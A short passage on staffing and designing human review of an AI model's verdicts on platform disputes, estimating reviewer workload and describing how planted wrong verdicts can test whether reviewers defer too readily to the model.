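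Suppose a platform decides 100,000 disputes a month and sends three groups of cases to human reviewers: 2,000 that involve a permanent ban, 10% of the others because the verdict is unstable or the evidence needs checking, and a random 1% of the rest. People would decide about 12,700 cases. At 15 minutes each, that is roughly 3,200 hours of work a month, or about 21 full-time reviewers. Harder investigations would need more, but the number is small for a company handling that many disputes.

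Human reviewers need the authority to reverse the model and enough time to contact the parties. They should read the statements and evidence before they see the model's verdict, because people tend to defer to a computer's answer. The platform can test for this by planting cases in which the model's verdict is wrong. If the reviewers reverse only 20% of those verdicts, they are missing 80% of the planted errors and are a weak check on the model.
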